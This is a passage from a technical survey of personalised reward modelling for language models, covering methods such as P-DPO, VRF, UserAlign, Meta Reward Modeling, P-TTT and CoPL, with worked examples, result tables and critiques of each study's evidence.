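| FaST's 20 weights | 75.3 | 69.4 | 80.6 | 75.3 |

The full reward model almost memorised its 64 or 50 training examples and then did worse on new ones, as expected of a model with far too many weights for the data. On ELIP, FaST's accuracy held up with as few as 16 examples. But ELIP's users were designed to differ in only three ways (expertise, level of detail and tone), so ELIP was bound to suit a method that assumes few dimensions.

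Named features let users see what the system has inferred about them and switch off any feature they dislike, but they also limit what the system can learn. GPT-4o wrote both the responses and the list of features, so the list is unlikely to include a quality that rarely varies across those responses. If Ben wants answers that cite their sources and no feature measures this, FaST will attribute his choices to another feature, perhaps precision, and more comparisons will not correct the mistake.

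### Personal settings inside the language model

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea earlier, without a separate reward model. Its method, P-RLHF, gives each user an embedding, a list of numbers placed before the prompt as though it were text. In one version, each user's embedding is a weighted mixture of a few shared embeddings, so users again differ only in their weights.

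The method trains the embeddings and the language model together with a personalised form of DPO, called P-DPO. Let G(u) stand for how much more the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one, compared with the starting model π₀, when it receives user u's embedding:

G(u) = log(π(y_chosen | x, u)/π₀(y_chosen | x)) − log(π(y_rejected | x, u)/π₀(y_rejected | x)).

P-DPO then minimises the average of

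−α · log σ(β · G(u)) − (1 − α) · log σ(β · G(0)),

where 0 stands for a generic user. The left-hand part fits the person who made the choice. The right-hand part fits the same choice as if the generic user had made it, so that the model has a sensible profile for people it has never met. The setting α, between 0 and 1, divides the effort between them.

In one test, Li and colleagues relabelled data from ten workers so that seven always preferred the longer of two summaries and three always preferred the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. The researchers count this as a success, because an empty response is the best possible one for someone who always prefers shorter text. The result also shows a risk of reward functions of this kind, which treat a choice of the shorter of two summaries as a wish for ever less text, and a strong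 optimiser will act on that.

On PRISM, P-DPO models beat a model trained with ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons, even though all the models had each participant's written profile. The margin is uncertain because GPT-4o played the participants and the researchers counted ties as wins for both sides. P-RLHF also can't learn a new user's preferences from a few comparisons without more training. It relies on the generic profile and any text the user provides, whereas PReF can fit weights for a new user immediately.

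*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moves the shared structure into the reward model's internal weights. Each user's adapter is the product of two matrices, one shared by all users and one personal. This can represent more complicated differences between people than a weighted sum can, but it needs many more numbers per person than PReF's six or eight. On the comparisons of Reddit summaries, the method predicted 74.65% of choices correctly with Llama 3 8B, against 73.25% for the best earlier method.

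### Keeping track of uncertainty

PReF uses its uncertainty about a user's weights to choose questions, but ignores that uncertainty when scoring responses. Lee and colleagues' method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), represents each user as a range of possible positions, with a centre and a spread. A neural network turns each of the user's comparisons into an estimate with a spread, and VRF averages these estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. For example, if one comparison gives a position of 0.2 with a spread of 0.5 and another gives 0.8 with a spread of 1, the first counts four times as much, and the combined estimate is 0.32 with a spread of 0.45.

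VRF gives each shared function a position and a spread, as it does each user. A user's weight on a function depends on how closely their positions and spreads match, so a new user's weights draw on patterns learned from other users.

VRF also makes less confident predictions when the functions that matter to a user disagree. Suppose two functions have equal weight, and one rates response A 3 points above response B while the other rates it 1 point below. The average gap is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance that the user prefers A. VRF divides this average by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the two gaps, here 4, and predicts 65% instead. This correction is imperfect because it treats a known balance of tastes as uncertainty. Cleo values two qualities equally, so VRF would still make less confident predictions for her after a thousand comparisons.

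Lee and colleagues compared the methods on PersonalLLM, a dataset whose simulated users are mixtures of existing reward models. These are the percentages of choices predicted correctly when the users' tastes were most diverse:

| Method | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| LoRe | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| PReF | 94.4 | 81.1 |
| VRF | 95.6 | 95.1 |

PReF did better than the pooled model for users it had trained on, but more than nine points worse for new users, whom it is meant to help. Lee and colleagues ran all the tests and have an interest in their own method, so PReF may be capable of better results. Still, the result shows that fitting a few weights to each user can work worse than ignoring individual differences.

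On PRISM's real ratings, the differences were much smaller. The pooled model correctly predicted 60.1% of choices, LoRe 60.0% and VRF 61.8%. VRF's clearest gain there was in calibration. Its predicted probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by 2.7 percentage points, against 8.4 for the pooled model. VRF also estimates a user's weights faster, taking 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has read the comparisons, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for the methods that fit weights by optimisation.

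### UserAlign and answers without noise

A system that only has to answer one question well doesn't need learned dimensions. UserAlign, the method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, uses an off-the-shelf model to describe each response in its pool with a list of numbers (64 for text). Ten comparisons are too few to measure how much a user values each of the 64, but UserAlign only needs to find the best of 20 responses.

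At each step, UserAlign finds the weights that best explain the user's answers so far and picks the response that scores highest under them. It then picks a challenger, the response that could beat this leader by the most under any weights not yet ruled out. The user compares the two. UserAlign stops when no challenger could win by more than a set margin.

The method is fast because it treats every answer as free of noise. Each choice rules out all the weights that would have favoured the other response, just as each of Ben's answers cut the remaining range in half. The researchers also tested a version that allows for noise. It needs many more comparisons but, unlike the fast version, it is guaranteed to find a nearly best response with a probability that the developer can set in advance, provided people follow the Bradley–Terry model.

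In the example, Ben has a 17% chance of picking the warm answer to question 1. If he did, the system would rule out his true weight and spend its other three questions on the wrong half of the range. Overall, it would show him B about 80% of the time. Asking three questions like the first and following the majority would put him in the right half 92% of the time, but the system would learn less about exactly where he is. When answers contradict one another so badly that no weights remain, UserAlign falls back on the weights that fit them best, but it would not detect a single mistaken answer that is consistent with the others.

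The researchers defend the assumption for short sessions in which people have clear, stable preferences. They tested it with 960 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half judged by their own tastes, and the rest played a character. Some chose among answers to questions such as what to cook for dinner, and others chose among images. The table shows how often participants who followed their own tastes preferred the selected response to the default response from GPT-4o or its image counterpart.

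| How the system selected the response | Food, 5 comparisons | Food, 10 comparisons | Images, 10 comparisons | Images, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Comparisons of random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| At random, with no comparisons | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |

Most of the benefit came from asking people anything, since random pairs already raised the win rate to between 73% and 79%. UserAlign's largest advantage over random pairs was nine points, for food after ten comparisons, and this is slightly less than twice the standard error of the difference. Participants had probably seen and chosen the winning response during the session, which may have made them more likely to choose it again at the end.

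Dinner suggestions suit this method because people know what they like to eat and can judge the options at a glance. Ana would need much longer to compare ten pairs of explanations of a blood test. Over 30 questions, she would make 300 comparisons with UserAlign, ten for each question, but only 15 in total with PReF, which would reuse the weights. The researchers suggest that using a person's earlier answers could reduce the number of comparisons.

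## View four: models can learn from other users how to adapt

In Lee and colleagues' test, PReF predicted the choices of users it had trained on better than a pooled model did, but was nine points worse than the pooled model with new users. This may be because PReF's training finds the shared functions that best explain the choices of people who have made many comparisons. Only after training does PReF have to fit those functions to someone who has made few.

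Meta-learning recreates this situation during training. The system adapts to an existing user from a few of their comparisons, and the developer tests it on other comparisons by the same person. If it predicts those badly, training changes the parts of the system that all users share so that adaptation works better next time. Thousands of these rounds prepare the system to adapt to a new user like Ben.

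Reward factorisation uses data from other users to learn the dimensions on which people differ. Meta-learning can also use that data to learn a starting point, a rule for how much to adjust after each answer, or a way of reading examples in a prompt. A meta-learning system can use shared dimensions too, but it doesn't have to.

### The inner and outer steps

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which applies a standard form of meta-learning to reward models. As in PReF, a user's reward is a weighted sum of shared functions. Training splits each user's comparisons into a practice set and a test set, then alternates between two steps.

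The inner step adapts to one user. It starts from weights w₀, which are the same for everyone, and moves them in the direction that most quickly reduces the Bradley–Terry loss on the practice set:

w_u = w₀ − α · gradient of the practice loss at w₀,

where α sets the size of the move. The outer step then improves the starting point, using the loss that remains on the test sets after adaptation:

new w₀ = w₀ − β · gradient of the total test loss at the adapted weights w_u.

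The outer step takes the gradient with respect to w₀, so it accounts for how changing the starting point would change the adapted weights. It adjusts the shared functions in the same way.

For a single comparison, the inner step adds α(1 − p)z to the weights, where z is the chosen response's scores minus the rejected one's, and p is the probability the model gave to the choice. Suppose w₀ is 0.6 for both empathy and precision, α is 0.4, and Ben picks B over A. The model gave this choice a probability of 0.5, and z is −2 for empathy and 2 for precision. His weights become 0.2 and 1.0, which are exactly right. If Ana picks A, the same step gives her weights of 1.0 and 0.2.

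If the weights started at zero, the same answer would give Ben weights of −0.4 and 0.4. The system would still show him B, but it would count kindness against a response. Adding a kind sentence to B that raised its empathy score from 0 to 1 would make Ben like it slightly more, but the system would halve its score. His test comparisons would reveal this mistake, and the outer step would raise the starting weight on empathy. Ana's test comparisons would likewise lead it to raise the starting weight on precision.

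Pooled training can also find sensible average weights, but it optimises them to predict well without adaptation, whereas the outer step optimises them to predict well after adaptation.

One answer is still only one answer. Ben picks A 17% of the time, and the system would then give him Ana's weights.

### Meta Reward Modeling on real ratings

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on 1,287 PRISM participants and on 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained on half the people in each dataset and treated the other half as new users. Each new user in the Reddit dataset supplied 50 comparisons, and each new user in PRISM supplied half of their roughly six conversations. The table shows the percentage of new users' remaining choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random splits of the users.

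| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 comparisons per training user | Reddit, 150 per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| MRM | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| MRM on a newer base model | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

The first MRM row is the fair comparison, because the newer base model was already better before any personalisation, by 0.6 points on PRISM and almost two points on Reddit. In that row, MRM beats the pooled model by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 to 1.3 points on Reddit. The judgements come from real people, so this result deserves more weight than a larger gain with simulated users, but few people would notice such a small difference.

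When the researchers removed the meta-learning and trained each user's weights separately, accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the pooled model. More than half of the gain from meta-learning therefore came from undoing the harm of fitting personal weights to scarce feedback. The shared functions also help, since replacing them with a single network that adapts as a whole reduced accuracy to 63.8%. Using more than two functions did not noticeably improve accuracy.

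MRM is also designed to help the users it serves worst. In the outer step, it multiplies each user's test loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is a threshold that half the losses in the batch exceed and γ controls how sharply the multiplier changes. With γ at 0.5, as in the main tests, a loss 0.5 above the threshold is multiplied by 0.73 and a loss 0.5 below it by 0.27.

Among new PRISM users, accuracy for the worst-served tenth rose only from 37.2% to 37.9%, still well below guessing. Some of this shortfall is due to chance. If true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had 20 test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would average about 46%. The rest of the shortfall suggests that the model really is less accurate for some people.

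A high loss can come from unusual tastes or from careless answers, and the formula treats both alike. That may explain why concentrating on the hardest tenth of users in each batch, instead of the hardest half, lowered overall accuracy without helping the worst-served users.

### Adapting from examples in the prompt

A model can also adapt to a user without changing its weights, by reading the user's earlier comparisons in its prompt. This is the inner step. The outer step is ordinary training, which teaches the model how past choices bear on new ones. Each training example contains some of one user's comparisons and a further choice by that user for the model to predict.

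According to Cai and colleagues, FSPO (Singh et al., 2025) combines this idea with DPO. It trains the language model itself to write responses that suit the person, so it needs no separate reward model. Few real people have supplied enough comparisons, so it trains on synthetic users.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies how well a model adapts from a prompt to people unlike those in its training data. It analyses a simplified transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with a single layer. The transformer records each choice as +1 or −1, averages the choices together with the differences between the responses, and uses a fixed rule learned from other users to convert that average into a prediction.

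The weakness is that the rule is fixed. Suppose every pair differs by one unit of a single quality. A user whose weight on that quality is 1 has an average choice of 0.46, so a model trained on such users learns to multiply the average by 2.16. A user whose weight is 3 has an average of 0.91, and the model estimates their weight at 1.96. The average can't exceed 1 however strong the preference is, so the estimate can't exceed 2.16 however many examples the user gives.

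Sun and colleagues' proof covers only the simplified transformer, so it does not support their conclusion that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible. Logistic regression, for example, would recover a weight of 3 from enough of the same comparisons.

Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since strong preferences usually produce quick decisions. In the standard model of such decisions, the average choice divided by twice the average response time equals the gap between the two rewards. For a weight of 3, the average choice is 0.905 and the average time is 0.151 in the model's units, and 0.905/(2 × 0.151) gives 3 again. This removes the compression, so a fixed rule can work for everyone.

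| Training data for GPT-2 | People like those in training | People unlike them |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated choices | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Simulated choices and response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, 16 examples | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Food choices and response times, 16 examples | 71.0% | 70.5% |

GPT-2 is a small language model from 2019. The food choices came from 42 people in a psychology experiment, who had rated every food beforehand, and the model received those ratings. Decision times are harder to interpret when people choose between responses to a prompt, because a long response takes longer to read whatever the reader thinks of it, and Ana may take a break before choosing. The theory also averages over several people with the same tastes, and a system would first have to find them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be difficult to collect reliably and suggest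 looking for other signals of how strong a preference is.

### Temporary weights

A model may also use the examples in its prompt without learning which responses the user preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Context Is Not Enough* by swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in a user's past comparisons, so that they described someone with the opposite tastes. Reward models given the comparisons in their prompts changed only 14.05% of the predictions they had got right before the swap.

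The models did use the examples. On one dataset, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48.44% to 97.06%. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. A model might learn, for instance, that people who ask about blood tests prefer warm answers, and then disregard Ben's repeated choice of precise ones. Rewording the prompt didn't help.

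Their method, P-TTT, writes each past choice into a small part of the model's weights, which the researchers call fast weights because they change while the model is in use. The model first turns each response into a list of numbers, k. Each comparison then changes the temporary weights W by

η · v(k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ,

where v is a direction inside the model associated with high rewards and η sets the size of the change. A new response that resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one now scores higher.

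Suppose k contains only a response's empathy and precision scores. When Ben picks B over A, the difference is −2 for empathy and 2 for precision. A new response with scores of 0.5 and 1.5 then gains in proportion to −2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 2, and one with 1.5 and 0.5 loses as much. If Ben had picked A, both changes would have had the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the model, reversing all of a user's choices exactly reverses the adjustment.

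Reversing the labels changed 77.81% of the full model's predictions. The figure doesn't have to reach 100%, because part of the score is shared by all users and doesn't depend on the labels.

The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. In UF-P-2, simulated users care most about either helpfulness or honesty, and UF-P-4 adds users who put truthfulness or following instructions first.

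| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 49.88 | 58.35 | 48.83 |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.33 | 60.46 | 51.05 |
| MRM | 69.55 | 59.40 | 58.23 |
| P-TTT | 75.40 | 64.00 | 61.27 |

Across these datasets and two models, P-TTT beat the best alternative by an average of 3.94 points. It was also 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning for each user, and 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as including the comparisons in the prompt, because the model does not have to process them for every response.

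The label test is convincing evidence that a model can benefit from a person's history without learning that person's preferences. Wang and colleagues used models with at most about a billion parameters, though, and the result may apply less to large models, which could be better at connecting a label to a long response. All their users were also simulated. MRM beat the pooled model by almost 20 points on UF-P-2 but by less than one on PRISM's real ratings, so P-TTT's lead could shrink on real ratings too.

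### Borrowing from similar users

Online shops recommend products by finding customers who bought similar things. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to model responses. It builds a network that links each user to every response they judged, with one kind of link for chosen responses and another for rejected ones.

Links can connect people who have not judged any of the same responses. Suppose Ana and Dev both chose response 1, and Dev and Eva both chose response 2. Ana's choices then help predict Eva's, because both are linked to Dev. CoPL gives every user and response a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list from those of its neighbours, so information travels further with each round. A reward model uses a user's list to select one of eight adapters, and training tends to assign people with similar tastes to the same adapter.

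CoPL needs no further training for a new user. It finds existing users who liked some of the same responses, checks how well their predicted preferences match the new user's choices, and averages their lists, giving more weight to better matches. In the simplest setting, a neighbour's weight is proportional to the probability that they would have made all the new user's choices. Suppose a new user picks B over A twice. A neighbour like Ben would have done so with probability 0.69 and one like Ana with probability 0.03. With one neighbour of each kind, the one like Ben gets 96% of the weight.

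Choi and colleagues tested CoPL with 10,000 simulated users. With two groups of users and eight comparisons per user, it predicted 63.9% of new users' choices, against 62.8% for a pooled model. With four groups and 16 comparisons per user, CoPL scored 61.6% and the pooled model 55.7%. Separate models trained with knowledge of the true groups did about as well as CoPL. Averaging the neighbours' lists without weights gave 59.9%, and fitting a list to the new user's own comparisons gave 59.2%.

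Overall accuracy can hide how poorly a pooled model does when users disagree. In the two-group test, the pooled model predicted 74.5% of pairs correctly where the groups agreed, but only 49.9% where they disagreed, which is no better than chance. This suggests it had learned only the preferences the groups shared.

CoPL depends on different people judging the same responses. Its simulated users all drew from one list of 25,993 pairs. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so they have almost no judged responses in common, and the same would be true of most conversations with an assistant.

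*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by comparing descriptions of users. Its reward model writes a description of what a user wants and a scoring guide, then scores the responses. It can repeat this several times and average the results. It can also add scores based on the histories of similar users, whom it finds by sorting everyone into 50 groups. The table shows its accuracy on a selection of PRISM's real ratings.

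| Scorings from the user's own history | Scorings from similar users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65.32% |
| 16 | 0 | 66.66% |
| 32 | 0 | 67.65% |
| 16 | 8 | 68.06% |
| 16 | 16 | 64.61% |
| 0 | 8 | 57.65% |

Using only similar users' histories lowered accuracy by almost eight points, to below the 63.27% that the pooled reward model scored in the same study. Adding eight similar users to 16 scorings of the user's own history helped a little, but 32 scorings of that history did almost as well, and the difference between the two is smaller than the standard errors. With 16 similar users, accuracy fell below that of a single personal scoring, perhaps because the additional people were less similar. On these ratings, other people's judgements could therefore supplement a person's own but not replace them.

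### When updates conflict

Sharing what users teach a model is harder when they want it to change in opposite ways. Training computes a gradient for each objective, which is the direction to change the model in to improve on that objective. Two gradients conflict when following one makes the other objective worse. If seven users' updates each move a model one unit towards warmth and three users' updates each move it one unit in the opposite direction, towards precision, the average update moves it 0.4 units towards warmth, leaving it further from what the three want than it was before training.

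One person's preferences can also conflict. Ana wants a lot of empathy and some precision, but an update that makes answers warmer may make them vaguer. Yang and colleagues designed Approximate Pareto Optimality (APO) to handle both kinds of conflict when each user has only a few comparisons.

APO first groups users whose updates are likely to agree. For each user, it finds the objective with the largest weighted loss, where the model serves that user worst. In this example, the model's loss is 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety.

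| Weights on helpfulness and safety | Weighted loss, helpfulness | Weighted loss, safety | Worst-served objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.24 | Helpfulness |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.32 | Safety |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 | Safety |

APO groups the second and third users together because both need the model to become safer first, even though the first two users have the most similar weights. It groups users whose weighted losses are in the same order, then divides those groups by how much each objective needs to change. In one test, the average score was 0.72 with this method and 0.70 with grouping by weights, although two of the eight groups did worse.

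Each group then trains a shared starting point. Every user's device looks for an update that brings the weighted losses closer to equality. The update must not worsen the worst-served objective, but it may temporarily worsen others within a limit. Without this allowance, training can get stuck at a trade-off the user doesn't want. A server averages the updates within the group.

A second phase prepares the group's starting point for adaptation. The devices adapt it using a few of their users' examples, and the server uses the results to improve it, much as in MRM. A new user joins the group whose needs best match their own and adapts that group's starting point with 20 examples.

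Yang and colleagues compare methods by hypervolume, which measures how good a range of trade-offs each method offers. With two objectives scored from 0 to 1, each available model covers a rectangle that stretches from zero to its two scores, and the hypervolume is the total area of the rectangles, counting overlaps once. Models that score (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) together cover 0.45. Adding a compromise at (0.6, 0.6) raises this to 0.54, but adding a model at (0.3, 0.3) changes nothing because the others already cover that area. With three objectives, the area becomes a volume.

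In a preliminary test with 15 users and 20 examples each, starting from a jointly trained model instead of a random one raised the hypervolume from 0.728 to 0.820. A random start is easy to beat, so the main tests are more informative. They compare APO with six alternatives, including FSPO, rewarded soups, DITTO and plain federated averaging. The table shows the best score among the alternatives, followed by APO's. The score is the average reward under each user's weights.

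| Model and dataset | Score | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Fed-ChatbotPA | 0.78 → 0.83 | 0.61 → 0.63 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.41 → 0.48 |
| Qwen, Fed-ChatbotPA | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.56 → 0.59 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.26 → 0.36 |

APO had the highest score in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and user group. In all four settings, it also beat federated averaging with the same first phase, so practising adaptation seems to add a benefit beyond that of sharing data.

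But a reward model did all the scoring, and the objectives were helpfulness, safety, honesty and truthfulness, which many developers want for every user. The tests don't show how APO would handle preferences that are more plausibly personal, such as warmth or brevity.

Yang and colleagues also prove limits on how far a new user can end up from the best model for them. In simplified form, after K steps of adaptation with S examples each,

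expected remaining gap ≤ (1 − c)^K · starting gap + v/S,

where c reflects how fast adaptation works and v how noisy the examples are. If c is 0.1, ten steps leave 35% of the starting gap. A better starting point shrinks that part, but only more examples per step can reduce the noise.

The proof assumes new examples at every step, so 20 examples would allow only five steps of four examples each. The starting gap is small only if the new user's weights are close to those of the group, so the guarantee is weakest for somebody who fits no group. A small gap also requires each update in joint training to reduce the worst-served loss by enough, which the researchers assume rather than derive from more basic conditions.

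### Learning the wrong lesson from other users

Training on other users helps only if they resemble the users who come later. The starting weights and step size in the MRM example are ideal for users like Ana and Ben. Cleo's weights match the starting weights exactly, but once she chooses between A and B, which she does at random, she is given Ana's or Ben's weights and no longer gets C. This happens because the step size learned from other users is too large for her.

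Synthetic users make such mistakes more likely if their creators divide them into neat types. A model trained on users who care most about either helpfulness or honesty learns to sort people into two groups, and doing so will raise its score on a test with more users of the same kind. Yang and colleagues object that FSPO's synthetic users may lack real people's subtler preferences about style, tone and context. In their tests, FSPO raised Llama's score on Fed-ChatbotPA from 0.72 to 0.78 but barely changed Qwen's on UltraFeedback, from 0.37 to 0.38. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic data, and the researchers were testing a rival to their own method.

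Training on real people avoids invented types, but a developer must also decide how strongly the system should react to a new user's answers. The right strength depends on how people's tastes are distributed. Strong reactions are better if users are like Ana and Ben, and weak ones are better if they are like Cleo.

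## How much do people differ, and in what pattern?

If people's tastes differ little compared with what they have in common, a pooled model is nearly as good as a personal one. If they differ a lot but along a few dimensions, a model can learn what a new person wants from a few comparisons. Neither approach would work if the differences were large and irregular. Suppose Ben wanted precision about his blood test, comfort about his taxes and jokes about his car, and nobody else had the same combination. The average answer would suit him badly, and his choices on one subject and other people's choices would be little help in predicting what he wanted on the next, so he would have to say what he wanted each time.

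### When differences between users help

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) analyses the case in which people differ along a few dimensions, so each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared functions, as in PReF. The system must learn the functions and each user's weights together, and disagreement between users can make this easier.

Suppose the system scores answers about taxes correctly but mixes up empathy and precision when it scores answers about blood tests, so it treats A as the precise answer and B as the kind one. Cleo values the two qualities equally, so her reward for both A and B is 1.2 with or without the swap, and no amount of feedback from people like her would reveal the mistake. Then Ana joins. Her choices between tax answers show that she values empathy, so when she asks about her blood test, the system shows her B, which has a reward of 0.4, instead of A,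 which has a reward of 2.0. If the system had learned from people like Ana and Ben from the start, their feedback would have revealed the mistake. The swap changes the predicted reward for A by 1.6 for each of them, so they would have kept making choices to which the system had assigned a low probability.

Kang measures success by regret, the reward users lose because the system's top-ranked response isn't really their best one:

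total regret = sum over rounds of the average of [r_u(x, best response) − r_u(x, top-ranked response)],

where the average covers users and prompts. Showing Ana B instead of A costs 1.6. A system that made this mistake in one round out of ten would add 0.16 to its total regret every round, forever. If total regret is bounded, the costly mistakes eventually die out. Logarithmic growth is slow but never stops. The logarithm of the number of rounds doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000.

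The diversity condition compares the true model with rival models that give users almost the same weights but recommend worse responses. Write g(x, y) for the error in a rival's scores for a response on the shared functions. The resulting error in user u's reward is w_u · g(x, y), and Kang looks at

D = the smallest average of (w_u · g(x, y))² among all such rivals.

Users are diverse enough if D stays above zero as the rivals' weights approach the true ones. In the example, response A has a g of −2 for empathy and 2 for precision. The squared error is 2.56 for Ana and for Ben, but zero for Cleo.

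It is enough for users' weights to span all the shared functions, meaning the average of w_u w_uᵀ has no zero eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are 0.72 and 0.32 with equal numbers of Anas and Bens, but 0.72 and 0 with only Cleos. Full span isn't always necessary, because an error that never changes anyone's best response does no harm.

Kang proves that when the condition holds, a simple greedy learner has bounded total regret. After each comparison, this learner refits the model to all the data and samples responses at random, favouring those that now score highest. It runs no deliberate experiments, but every response keeps some chance of appearing. According to Kang, when the condition fails, total regret grows at least logarithmically for every learner that samples responses about as broadly as this one.

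The proofs assume a finite set of users, exactly linear rewards, and limits on how widely the possible models can vary. They also assume that every user's best response beats the second best by some minimum margin. Ana's favourite beats the runner-up by 0.68, but a user with weights of 0.54 on empathy and 0.66 on precision gets 1.32 from both B and C, so the theorem doesn't apply to a population that includes them. The margin is also hard to guarantee because language models can word the same answer in many nearly identical ways. Kang defends the assumption by arguing that weak preferences are often ambiguous, so a model may reasonably ignore differences too small to notice.

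The negative half of the theorem appears to be vacuous as stated. A lemma in the appendix shows that, under the assumptions, any model that recommends worse responses must also predict users' choices measurably worse. The paper proves elsewhere that this property is equivalent to diversity. The assumptions therefore seem to guarantee diversity, which leaves no case in which regret has to grow. The swapped-scores example does not illustrate Kang's lower bound either. In a population of Cleos, the mistake harms nobody until Ana arrives, and the theorem covers only a fixed set of users. The example is still a good reason to want diverse training users.

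A bounded total can also be very large. Kang simulated ten users and ten shared functions for 400,000 rounds. In the run that settled fastest, the last mistake came at round 102,781, after about 10,000 comparisons per user. The average PRISM participant supplied at most 48 comparisons. Kang ran each setting only once. All the simulated populations were diverse enough, so the simulations don't show what happens without that diversity.

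### Searching real ratings for individual tastes

Kang assumes that people differ along shared dimensions. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for such differences in real ratings. Their method splits each user's weights into a common part and a personal part:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

With equal numbers of users like Ana and Ben, the common part w̄ is 0.6 for both qualities. Ana's personal part δ_u is 0.4 for empathy and −0.4 for precision, and Ben's is the reverse. The method learns both parts and the shared functions together, with separate penalties to keep each part small. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single model for everyone, and the drop in accuracy measures how much the personal parts contributed.

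The researchers applied the method to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset from a study of 15,000 people in five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 users who had each made at least 50 comparisons in English. Half of these users had made 225 or more, far more than PRISM's participants had made.

An existing reward model predicted 64.0% of the Community Alignment users' choices, and the new method did 3.0 points better. Setting every user's personal part, δ_u, to zero changed the new method's accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so almost all of the improvement came from the common part. The personal parts still made no difference when the researchers removed the penalty on them, or when they looked only at the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. On both datasets, weights fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than weights fitted to someone else.

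Adapting to new users did not help either. For 60 people outside the training data, the common part alone predicted 66.6% of choices correctly. Accuracy was 65.4% after adapting to five of each person's comparisons and 66.1% after adapting to 50.

The preferences people shared were fairly stable within a dataset. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves, the common part learned from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as the common part learned from that other half (67.0% against 67.2%). But the common part learned from PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, worse than the existing reward model. So a developer can't assume that the average preferences of one group, answering one set of prompts, will suit another group answering different prompts.

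A method may find no individual tastes either because there are none or because it can't detect them. The researchers therefore tested theirs on 60 simulated users, who held opposite preferences on 37% of the pairs. One shared set of weights predicted 52.2% of their choices, and each user's own weights predicted 91.1%. The researchers also added an artificial preference to PRISM's real data, giving two groups of users opposite tastes. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, even with about 15 comparisons per user. PRISM therefore contains enough data for the method to detect a strong, simple division between people.

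The planted preference was large, at half the size of a typical difference between two responses, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed weaker or more complicated tastes. The method is also limited because it represents each response only by the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to describe it, and that model learned to score a response the same way for everyone. Barreto and colleagues found that pooled training can discard the information that distinguishes users. The planted preferences couldn't reveal such a loss, because the researchers built them from the same 4,096 numbers.

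The study also found that LoRe's released code put brackets and quotation marks around rejected responses but not around chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. Correcting this cut LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers confirmed that the fault had affected their published figures. The LoRe results that other teams reported on PRISM, 60.0% and 63.1%, do not appear to be affected.

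### Larger gains where users disagree more

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on three datasets with very different levels of disagreement. P-SOUPS contains simulated users with opposite preferences about expertise, level of detail and style. In the paper's version of PersonalLLM, eight reward models each simulate a user. TL;DR contains real judgements of Reddit summaries, taken from the five workers who contributed the most judgements.

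| Dataset | Pairs with any dissent | Pairs where at least 30% of users dissent | Users' agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

One study compared a pooled reward model with a separate model for each user, a shared model that takes the user's ID as input, and a reward model trained with Li and colleagues' two-part loss, which fits both the individual and a generic user. It also tested a method that infers a hidden profile from a user's comparisons, a meta-learning method called GPO, and a language model with the user's three most relevant past comparisons in its prompt.

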